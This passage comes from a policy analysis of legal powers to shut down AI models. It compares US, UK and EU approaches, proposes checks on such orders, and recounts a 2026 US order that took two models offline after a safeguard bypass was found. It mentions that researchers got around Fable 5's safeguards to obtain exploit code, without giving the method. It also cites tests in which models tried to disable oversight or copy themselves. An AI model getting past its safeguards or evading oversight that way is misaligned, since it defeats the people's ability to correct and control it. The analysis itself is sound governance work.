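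| Evidence | The secretary's determination; no standard of proof | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasons for the measure; often an evaluation of the model |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State | European Commission |
| Duration | No limit | No limit; safety steps before reopening | No limit |
| Notice | Users and operators, as far as practicable; Congress, with no deadline | Parliament within seven days; written reasons to the operator for enforcement only | Usually ten working days for the provider to respond |
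| Review | Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Judicial review of the direction; High Court relief for enforcement | EU courts |
| Compensation | No provision | High Court can order it for enforcement only | No provision; a general claim against the EU for unlawful acts |
| Status | In committee on 26 November | Not adopted; government rejected the idea in September | In force |

The lack of a time limit matters most in the American bill, because a company that fixes the fault has no right to a new decision once the 48 hours for reconsideration have passed. If the company repaired its model in the tenth week of an order, the 60 days for going to court would also be over, and it would have to rely on the secretary's goodwill. A provision letting the company apply for release at any time would solve this without weakening the initial order.

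The evidence requirements also lead to different results. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that an agent has taken control of a water company's computers. A British minister could probably act, because reasonable grounds for belief do not require certainty. The American secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", which is difficult to do honestly at 40%. But since the bill sets no standard of proof, the secretary might make the determination anyway and leave the company to challenge it. A clear standard that required less certainty would be more useful in an emergency, and a court could apply it more consistently.

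### The case for and against a statutory power

The sponsors' best argument is that the US government has already caused a shutdown without a law designed for the purpose. Commerce officials restricted only foreign nationals' access to the two Anthropic models, Roll Call reports. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A dedicated law could let officials choose a narrower measure, require them to warn users, and give the company a clear route to court. Lieu says the bill would give the government "clear authority and process". The June case is a good reason to have a statute, but the sponsors' bill would not cover it unless they changed the definition of an incident.

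Supporters also argue that it is better to settle the rules before a crisis. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to other servers. If a model did this outside a test, officials would have little time to work out which law applied. Preparing the company matters just as much, and the British clause is stronger on this point because its exercises would show whether a direction could reach the right people and machines.

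Critics doubt that a national order would prevent much harm. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, says that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and that stopping them all to deal with one would do more damage than the incident. The executive also argues that an emergency power would not have prevented the incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests, because a misconfigured network caused them. Both are reasonable objections to a law whose only remedy is a full shutdown. But the American bill lets the secretary order a single account suspended, and a power that doesn't prevent an incident may still limit the damage.

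The same article cites Article 55 of the EU AI Act as a better approach because it requires continuous testing, monitoring and incident reporting without a "red button". The article omits Article 93, which provides a power to withdraw the model. The Act contains both, so it doesn't support the view that lawmakers must choose between them.

Regulation may also delay access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures predate the October amendment and do not measure how a shutdown power would affect releases. A power that officials use once every few years would probably deter developers less than a requirement, such as Kidron's, to get approval for every model. But a developer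 might still avoid a country where the grounds for a shutdown were vague.

The Trump administration's general policy is to avoid new duties on AI companies. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On that view, annual rulemaking and daily penalties could slow American companies down, and a switch required only by California would add to a patchwork of state rules. The order predates Lieu and Moran's bill, so it shows the administration's general approach, not its response to the bill. The administration's use of export controls in June also shows that it accepts some government restrictions on models. Its policy leaves room for a narrow federal power, but opponents could argue that a new law is unnecessary because the government has already suspended two models under an old one.

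## Institutional checks on the power to order a shutdown

A government that can order a shutdown can do harm in several ways. Officials may stop a harmless system by mistake, which is a serious risk if most alarms are false. They may target a company for political reasons or to help its competitors. They may leave an order in force after the danger has passed. Even a justified order can disrupt hospitals, banks and other essential services.

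The US government has already been accused of misusing a different power for political ends. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons, the department blacklisted the company under a procurement law normally reserved for foreign adversaries, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation. Ryoji Morii, a company founder, told TechRound that the power to order a shutdown invites abuse if too few people hold it and is useless in an emergency if too many do.

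Nine checks could reduce these risks. The delays in the table are estimates for a government that has prepared in advance.

| Check | Harm it mainly limits | Delay before the first order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined trigger and standard of evidence | Error and misuse | Minutes for suspicion, days for proof |
| Approval by a second body | Error and misuse | 10 to 30 minutes if someone is on call |
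| Least restrictive sufficient step | Disruption | Minutes, if the company has built the options |
| Continuity assessment | Disruption | Minutes with an up-to-date register, hours without |
| Automatic expiry | Indefinite extension | None |
| Fast independent review | Error, misuse and extension | None, if it follows the order |
| Published reasons and a report to the legislature | Misuse and extension | Minutes for a short notice |
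| Compensation | Misuse, and losses caused by error | None |
| Outside verification and exercises | Error and disruption | None; practice should reduce delay |

### A defined trigger and a standard of evidence

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens human welfare, the environment or, in a war or terrorist attack, the country's security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy. Ministers can make regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and the need for them is urgent. The minister must also declare that the regulations' effect is proportionate.

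Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 is much looser. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency" (govinfo). The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce criticises the Act in *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025) for leaving "war" and "national emergency" undefined. The Department of Justice discussed the radio power in a legal opinion in June 1941, when the United States was still at peace, and the same opinion considered censorship of the mail. If a power to shut down AI systems had a similar trigger, officials could present almost any dispute with a developer as an emergency.

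American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when share prices fall sharply, without relying on an official's judgement. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. An automatic trigger prevents favouritism and is fast. On 16 March 2020 the index passed the 7% mark one second after trading opened, according to the New York Stock Exchange's proposal to make the rules permanent, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021).

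AI has no number comparable to a share index, which everyone can see. Most of the evidence about a dangerous model is in one company's logs, which the company or even the model might alter, so people will have to judge the evidence.

A precise trigger might miss a danger that nobody foresaw. The British definition largely avoids this problem because it depends on an emergency's consequences, not its cause. It would cover an unfamiliar kind of AI failure that was about to cut off a city's water. The standard of evidence can also vary with the length of the order. Reasonable suspicion is enough for a few hours, because a short mistaken shutdown does less harm than a long one. An extension can require stronger evidence, because officials should know more by then.

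### Approval by a second body

India has used internet shutdowns far more often than any other country, so its rules have been tested the most. Normally only the home secretary, the top civil servant in the national or a state home ministry, can order one. If the home secretary is unavailable, a less senior official can act, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the home secretary must consider the case independently before confirming the order and take account of anything that has changed.

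Confirmation comes after the order, so it adds no delay. But both officials belong to the same ministry and may face the same political pressure. When the British Parliament debated its emergency law, the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed a more independent check (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). A joint committee of both Houses would have examined emergency regulations before the rest of Parliament did, with the parties represented on it as in the Commons, but the proposal did not become law.

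For a short AI shutdown, a minister and a technical officer from a separate body could approve the order together. The technical officer might just go along with the minister, since few people want to be responsible for blocking a response to a disaster. Direct access to the company's logs would let the officer check the evidence without relying on the minister's summary. The officer should also record the reasons for agreeing, so that a reviewer can later see whether the evidence supported them. The law should name deputies in case the minister or the officer is unreachable, as with two-of-three approval for a technical switch.

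### The least restrictive step and the continuity assessment

The Indian case arose from a communications blackout that the government imposed on Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. The government argued that it lacked the technology to block only some internet services. The Supreme Court of India replied that accepting this argument would give it "a free pass" to block the whole internet every time. The court ruled that officials may use only the least restrictive measure that meets the need, and its area and duration must match the emergency.

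An AI company could make the same argument if it had never built a way to suspend one function or one group of users. A law that requires the least restrictive step must therefore also require companies to build milder options in advance. The geographical limits in the Indian rules are less useful for AI, because an attacker can reach a hosted model from anywhere. An order should instead specify accounts, functions or types of request. The legal basis also differs, because the Indian court was protecting freedom of speech and the freedom to do business online. A court might demand less justification for suspending an agent that processes invoices.

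A mild measure can fail and waste the time in which a stronger one would have worked, so the rule should require the least restrictive step that would be sufficient. Officials could begin with a full shutdown if they could explain why nothing less would work in time. They could also write the next step into the order, so that the company would suspend the whole model if, for example, the attack resumed from new accounts.

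In a continuity assessment, officials work out which essential services an order would interrupt and how those services would cope. The Supreme Court of India told officials to consider restoring access to hospitals, government websites and limited online banking in places where the full internet was unlikely to return soon. Such an assessment is harder for AI because nobody may know which hospitals use a model. Officials should be able to issue a short-term order before the assessment is complete. They could telephone the services on an existing register first and finish the assessment within a day, before deciding whether to extend the order.

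### Automatic expiry

Emergency regulations under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* last at most 30 days. A minister must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is not sitting, it must normally return within about five days. Parliament can also amend the regulations or end them early.

These limits have gaps. The seven days begin when the minister puts the regulations before Parliament, not when they take effect. The Act also lets a minister make new regulations when the old ones lapse, and nothing in it prevents this even after Parliament has refused approval. An amendment recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) would have ended any series of renewed regulations after 90 days, but the Act has no such cap. The rules may change. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call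 for Views* (2026) invited comments on the Act until 4 October.

Section 706 has different rules on duration for radio and wire communications. The president can suspend radio regulations "for such time as he may see fit". An executive order of December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations remained in force until February 1947, almost 18 months after the Second World War ended. Powers over wire communications, such as telephone lines, must end no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends. Congress can also end them earlier by a resolution that does not need the president's signature. JURIST overlooks this when it says that Congress has no oversight. However, the safeguard may no longer be valid, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision without presenting the measure to the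 president. An AI statute should therefore make a shutdown order expire automatically unless the legislature votes to extend it.

The Indian court ruled in January 2020 that indefinite internet shutdowns were unlawful, but it did not restore service in Jammu and Kashmir. According to Human Rights Watch's *India*, fast mobile internet there was off for 550 days, until February 2021. The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* now limit each order to 15 days, but do not prevent officials from issuing another.

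Trading halts show how each extension can require stronger grounds. Exchanges can use the 7% halt only once a day, so a second halt requires a 13% fall in prices. Trading also resumes in an orderly way, through an auction for each share, as NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains. On two of NYSE's exchanges, if the auction cannot settle on a price within set limits, the system widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

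The main danger of automatic expiry is that a dangerous AI system might restart because an official missed a deadline. Although a pause may calm traders, it will not make a faulty model safer. But an expired order does not force a company to restart its model, and the company would still be responsible for any harm. The law could also let a judge grant one extension of a few hours while considering a late application.

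### Independent review and published reasons

Indian shutdown orders go to a review committee, which must meet within five days. The committee can cancel an order, but all its members are senior officials. At national level they are the cabinet secretary and the heads of the legal affairs and telecommunications departments. Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* criticises the Supreme Court for leaving decisions to government authorities in this way. Such a committee may catch mistakes, but it protects poorly against misuse by the government.

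Courts are more independent, but people can challenge an order effectively only if they can read it. The 2020 ruling therefore required officials to publish every shutdown order. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) describes a case in West Bengal, where the state cut off the internet to prevent cheating in school examinations. The state published the order and the committee's findings only after someone sued. The High Court then suspended the shutdown as disproportionate.

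Compliance with the ruling has been poor:

- Of the 18 states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022, 11 did not publish their orders, Maheshwari and Daka report.
- Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* found that officials in six states were ignoring the ruling or using legal technicalities to avoid it.
- In January 2024 the Supreme Court heard that committees' findings were still unpublished, according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panels orders on JK internet curbs* (2024).
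- The court later dismissed a request to enforce its own guidelines, as Scroll.in's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns* reports.
- On 20 July 2026 officials cut off mobile internet in central Delhi for about eight hours during a protest march. A day later the order was still unpublished, and nobody outside government knew who had issued it, according to The Wire's *Telecom Companies 'Confirm' Delhi Internet Shutdown Order, Government Yet to Publish It*.

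The Wire also reports that India had 65 shutdowns in 2025. The ruling may have had some effect, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it, but the figure shows that a duty to publish is weak when officials lose nothing by ignoring it. An AI statute could make publication a condition of the order's validity, so that the company would no longer have to obey if a notice did not appear on a public register within an hour of the order.

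A frontier developer would be in a stronger position than an Indian mobile user, because it would receive the order and probably have lawyers who could go to court the same day. Its customers would not receive the order, so they should also have the right to ask for a review.

Publishing the reasons for a shutdown order could help an attacker if it revealed how officials had found the attack. The public notice can therefore give only the order's legal basis, scope and expiry time, while a judge and a legislative committee see the evidence in private. The government can publish fuller reasons once it has fixed the weakness. Judges may lack the technical knowledge to assess the evidence, but they can appoint an independent expert. The order stays in force during the review, so careful scrutiny doesn't give a dangerous system more time to act.

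### Compensation

Compensation makes a government bear some of the cost of its mistakes. Under section 706, the US government must pay owners when it uses or controls their stations. An owner who considers the offer too low receives 75% of it immediately and can sue for the rest. But the section doesn't require payment when the president only closes a station. An AI shutdown is more like a closure, so most companies would receive nothing under the same rule. British emergency regulations can allow the government to take property "with or without compensation".

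Officials who expect a large compensation bill might hesitate in a real emergency, and compensation might reward a developer whose carelessness caused the danger. Both problems are manageable if the money comes from a central fund rather than the budget of the department that issues the order. The fund could refuse to pay a developer whose own failure justified the shutdown but still pay blameless customers. An immediate partial payment matters most to small firms, which might otherwise go bankrupt before winning a case.

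### Outside verification and exercises

After a shutdown order, independent engineers should check whether the system has really stopped, whether the danger was real, and whether the repair works. Otherwise officials have to rely on the company's account, and the public has to rely on what officials say.

Practice beforehand makes an order faster and more reliable. During the four trading halts of March 2020, staff from exchanges and regulators joined a shared call before prices reached the 7% trigger. The exchanges then promptly halted more than 9,000 shares, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to act manually and stopped about a minute later, after about 4,400 contracts had been traded. A review by the exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The reviewers were judging their own system,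 though an earlier task force had recommended more testing and a backup in case the index became unavailable.

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as options markets did with about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. An AI company cannot undo the theft of a password, so a one-minute gap between two companies' shutdowns could matter much more in an AI emergency.

Exercises can cause disruption, but dummy accounts limit it. Inspectors may learn details that an attacker could use, but they can publish the result without those details. A government could also learn from near misses, as Sobel intended when he included a report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies.

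### Exclusivity

These checks are of little use if officials can get the same result through another law with weaker checks. A minister who had to persuade a judge to extend an AI shutdown might use an export-control law instead, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June. An exclusivity clause would prevent this by making the shutdown statute the only legal basis for such an order.

Before 2017, officials in India used a general law against public disorder to shut down the internet. In 2015, campaigners argued in the Gujarat High Court that the government should have used a narrower law on blocking websites, but the court let it use the general one. When the Supreme Court of India reviewed the newer shutdown rules in 2020, it quoted an older principle that officials must use a power in the way the law requires "or not at all". This principle governs how officials use a particular power,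 but does not necessarily stop them from choosing a different one.

Even replacing the old law may not ensure that officials follow the new safeguards. *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act*, a review by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, found that officials in several states were still citing the old rules after the 2024 rules had replaced them, and so avoided the newer safeguards. Some orders in Assam applied "until further orders" despite the 15-day limit. A police chief in Bihar ordered a shutdown without citing any law.

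The British Act works in the opposite way to an exclusivity clause, because a minister can use it only if existing laws would be too slow, too uncertain or not effective enough. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* describes it as a last resort with strict limits. This restriction keeps ministers from using very broad powers casually, but it also means that the Act's safeguards do not apply when another law will do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government relaxed some of councils' duties in adult social care and suspended several protections for children in care. The British Association of Social Workers' guide *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* notes that the government did not use the Act for either change.

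The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 has an exclusivity clause, which made the Act's own procedures and those of the criminal wiretapping laws the only lawful means of electronic surveillance within its scope. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration intercepted communications without the warrants the Act required. It argued, among other things, that Congress had implicitly permitted this by authorising military force. In 2008 Congress added that only an explicit law could create another exception. An AI statute should include a similar requirement from the start.

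The clause also has to define what counts as a shutdown. If it applied only to orders meant to stop a dangerous model, officials could avoid it by stating a different purpose. A test based on effects would be harder to evade. It could cover any order likely to cut off most of a model's users in the country, even if the order itself restricted only some of them. Ordinary court injunctions and search warrants could remain outside the clause, since a judge already supervises them.

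Making the statute the only legal basis for a shutdown order could leave officials powerless against a real danger it failed to cover, such as the pathogen case that the American bill seems to miss. The best solution is a wider trigger. To allow a quick response if the trigger still misses a danger, the statute could also let officials use another law for up to 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless it met the statute's requirements, so officials could not bypass the checks permanently.

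### A timetable that combines speed and scrutiny

Speed and scrutiny conflict mainly at the start of an emergency. A law can resolve much of the conflict by allowing a short shutdown order with limited approval and making each extension harder to obtain. The periods in the following timetable are illustrative.

| Order lasts until | Who must approve | Evidence of serious danger | Other requirements |
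| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 24 | Minister and a technical officer from a separate body | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Least restrictive sufficient step; quick check of essential services; public notice within an hour |
| Day 7 | Duty judge | Reasonable grounds to believe | Full continuity assessment; published reasons; report to the legislature |
| Day 30 | Court, after hearing the company and its customers | More likely than not | Independent test of the system |
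| Day 90 | Court and a vote of the legislature | Clear and convincing | Plan to repair the system or withdraw it permanently |

The order lapses at the end of each period unless the next set of people approves an extension. Officials must lift it earlier if the reason for it disappears. Widening an order or issuing a new one on the same facts does not reset the time limits. After 90 days the emergency power ends, and the government needs an ordinary law or court injunction to keep the system off.

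Suppose a water company reports that an AI agent is sending commands to its treatment plant. The agent uses a hosted model, and officials think there is a 40% chance that this is a real attack. The next table shows what happens if the alarm is true and if it is false.

| Time | True alarm | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 09:00 | The water company raises the alarm | The water company raises the alarm |
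| Monday, 09:20 | The minister and technical officer order the developer to suspend 200 accounts with similar activity | They make the same order |
| Monday, 11:00 | The attack resumes from new accounts, so they widen the order to all of the model's agent tools; ordinary chat continues | The commands have stopped, so the order stays as it is |
| Monday, 13:00 | Logs show that the agent tried to change a chemical dose | The water company discovers that a contractor was running an authorised security test |
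| Monday, 14:00 | A duty judge begins examining the evidence | Officials lift the order |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The judge extends the order to the following Monday | The order would have lapsed at 09:20 if officials had not lifted it |
| Friday | The developer repairs the fault, and outside engineers begin testing | The government publishes its reasons and explains the mistake |
| Following Monday | The court restores most tools but extends the ban on those that can control other computers | The 200 account holders can already claim compensation |
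| Day 16 | The remaining tools pass their tests, and officials lift the order | Nothing further |

The first order takes 20 minutes, enough time for an agent that acts once a second to take 1,200 actions. If the law required a judge's approval first, and approval took two hours, the agent would take 7,200 actions while the judge decided. The judge still has an important role in the true alarm, but examines the evidence while the agent is unable to act.

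This example assumes that suspending the 200 accounts costs $50,000 an hour, stopping all agent tools costs $500,000 an hour and stopping the whole model costs $2 million an hour. The false alarm then costs about $233,000. If officials had refused to admit their mistake, automatic expiry would have limited the cost to $1.2 million. A full shutdown lasting a week would have cost $336 million. The response to the true alarm costs about $83 million in its first week. Almost all of that cost comes after officials widen the order, so that stage needs better evidence and a more independent decision.

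The timetable is too slow for an attack that does all its damage in ten minutes. No minister will act in time, so the company's own monitors have to stop it. The timetable also provides little protection against deliberate abuse of the shutdown power that needs only a few hours. The Delhi shutdown in July 2026 lasted about eight hours, well within the 24 hours that the first stage allows. A government could similarly suspend an AI service on the day of a protest or election and lift the order before any judge saw it. A court should therefore review every order, including those that have already ended, and have the power to award compensation and refer officials who acted in bad faith for prosecution.

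## When one state's shutdown order reaches other states

Sovereignty over AI can mean being able to stop a dangerous system on one's own territory, or being able to keep using the systems one's services depend on. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI was defending the first ability when he backed the British shutdown clause. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, he said the UK is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down a threat on its own soil. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo and sells an alternative to foreign suppliers, was worried about the second. He told ITPro that Britain was handing foreign powers and companies "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure.

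A country's ability to keep using a model can conflict with the developer's ability to shut it down. If a country reaches an American model only through an API, it can lose the service overnight, but one company can stop the model everywhere. A foreign order may not interrupt the service when the country has its own copy, but the developer can't stop that copy if it turns out to be dangerous.

### The order of 12 June 2026

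In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it released two newer versions built on one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

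Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

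The table shows what happened on 12 June. Most of the details come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* gives the exact time of the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

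| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Whose word it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw its latest model | An unnamed official |
| 13:00 | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, without details of the threat | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 17:21 | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic, for the time |
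| About 22:00 | Both models are offline | Press reports |

If the source at Anthropic is right, the deadline passed at 14:30, almost three hours before the company had a written order. Users had no warning.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The letter covered transfers of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Violating it could have led to civil and criminal penalties.

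Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

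Officials probably based the order on nationality because export law was the quickest tool they had. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, reviews the alternatives and finds no American law that would clearly have let them immediately stop Americans from using a model within the United States.

It is uncertain whether export law covered foreign use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three Commerce advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 said remote use of software was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to call this a release of the technology. Commerce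 could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but much better suited to a model's weights than to access to a running model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a bypass but disagree about how dangerous it was. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he also said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest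 AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything. The only accounts of those calls come from the two sides.

In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests models.

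Anthropic says the bypass led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. These tests, which Anthropic ran itself, suggest that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they can't rule out a worse bypass.

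Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's description of the bypass, though it doesn't settle whether the company's executives took the warning seriously enough. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading.

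Officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Worries about China would help explain why the order included Mythos 5, since Amazon's bypass concerned only Fable 5.

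### The staged return

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

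Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, by Anthropic's own figures. The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of serious bypasses.

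Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer than American ones to regain access. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

### What allied users lost

The European Union's loss of access to Mythos is one of the better documented cases. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). According to B2B News' *The kill switch is real*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had access through Glasswing. Even a government's cyber defenders therefore depended on American permission. A submission published by the Social Cyber Institute says that Washington did not consult its allies in NATO or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

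There is less evidence from Britain. In a post quoted in Taylor's *What happens if America shuts off your AI?*, the Labour MP Al Carns wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. Because the hospitals were only running trials, patients probably did not depend on the model. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* says that the ban led governments and businesses to look for workarounds.

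Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, which left little time to build essential services on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) did warn of possible interruptions for companies that had already connected their software to Fable 5. The damage would have been much greater if the order had covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly one state can cut off others than of how much damage this does.

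### Whether dependence gives another state a kill switch

A foreign state has a kill switch over a service if the supplier is subject to that state's law and can cut off the service, and the customer has no quick replacement. Anthropic is subject to American law, and in June it withdrew both models within hours. Most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, but defenders who needed Mythos 5's particular skill had no equivalent.

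Many European politicians concluded that the US government had used a kill switch against them. Taylor calls the order an attack on European countries that use Anthropic's models. Christakis disagrees, because officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and Americans lost access too. The Strategist's *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age* similarly concludes that nobody in Washington intended to cut off an ally.

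Christakis is probably right about the intention on 12 June. His argument fits the period after 26 June less well, because the government then chose to let only American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Allied defenders were worse off than American ones for at least several days, whatever the original purpose. A government can also use the same legal power deliberately next time, so good intentions in June offer only limited reassurance.

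An earlier dispute concerned hardware. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American experts had stated that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued a few days later that building kill switches into chips would help hackers.

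No public evidence shows that anyone can switch off an H20 remotely, though an outsider would struggle to prove that nobody can. The US government applied pressure more simply, by requiring a licence for H20 sales from April 2025, which halted them until it changed course in July. Chips already in China kept working. An order to stop a hosted model takes effect the same evening, whereas a supply ban limits what a country can build over the following months.

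The dispute between the International Criminal Court and Microsoft involved one person's email account. President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected. Both statements can be true, because the court as a whole kept its services. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect Khan.

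Khan's case is stronger evidence of a foreign kill switch than the H20 dispute, because he lost a service after a foreign government's order, and the cut-off required no hidden device. The loss was narrow, though, and Khan could replace an email account far more easily than a bank could replace its fraud checks. In a Proton survey cited by ITPro, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services. The survey is weak evidence of how likely a cut-off is, because it measured only worry and Proton sells a European alternative.

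### Whether a state needs its own switch

The UK government rejected a domestic kill switch on 11 September, arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by*, the government also said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that it would rely on its AI Security Institute and better cyber defences. It was still considering whether the most serious risks needed further targeted measures.

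Whether this reply is convincing depends on where the dangerous system runs.

| Where the system runs | Where it does harm | What a British shutdown power could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Britain | Stop the system |
| Britain | Another country | Stop the system and protect people abroad |
| Another country | Britain | Stop British machines it has taken over, but not the system itself |
| Another country | Another country | Nothing |

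The government is right about systems that run abroad. Blocking British users from a model would not stop an attacker overseas from using it against a British hospital. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, and Britain, which has few leading developers, would find it even harder.

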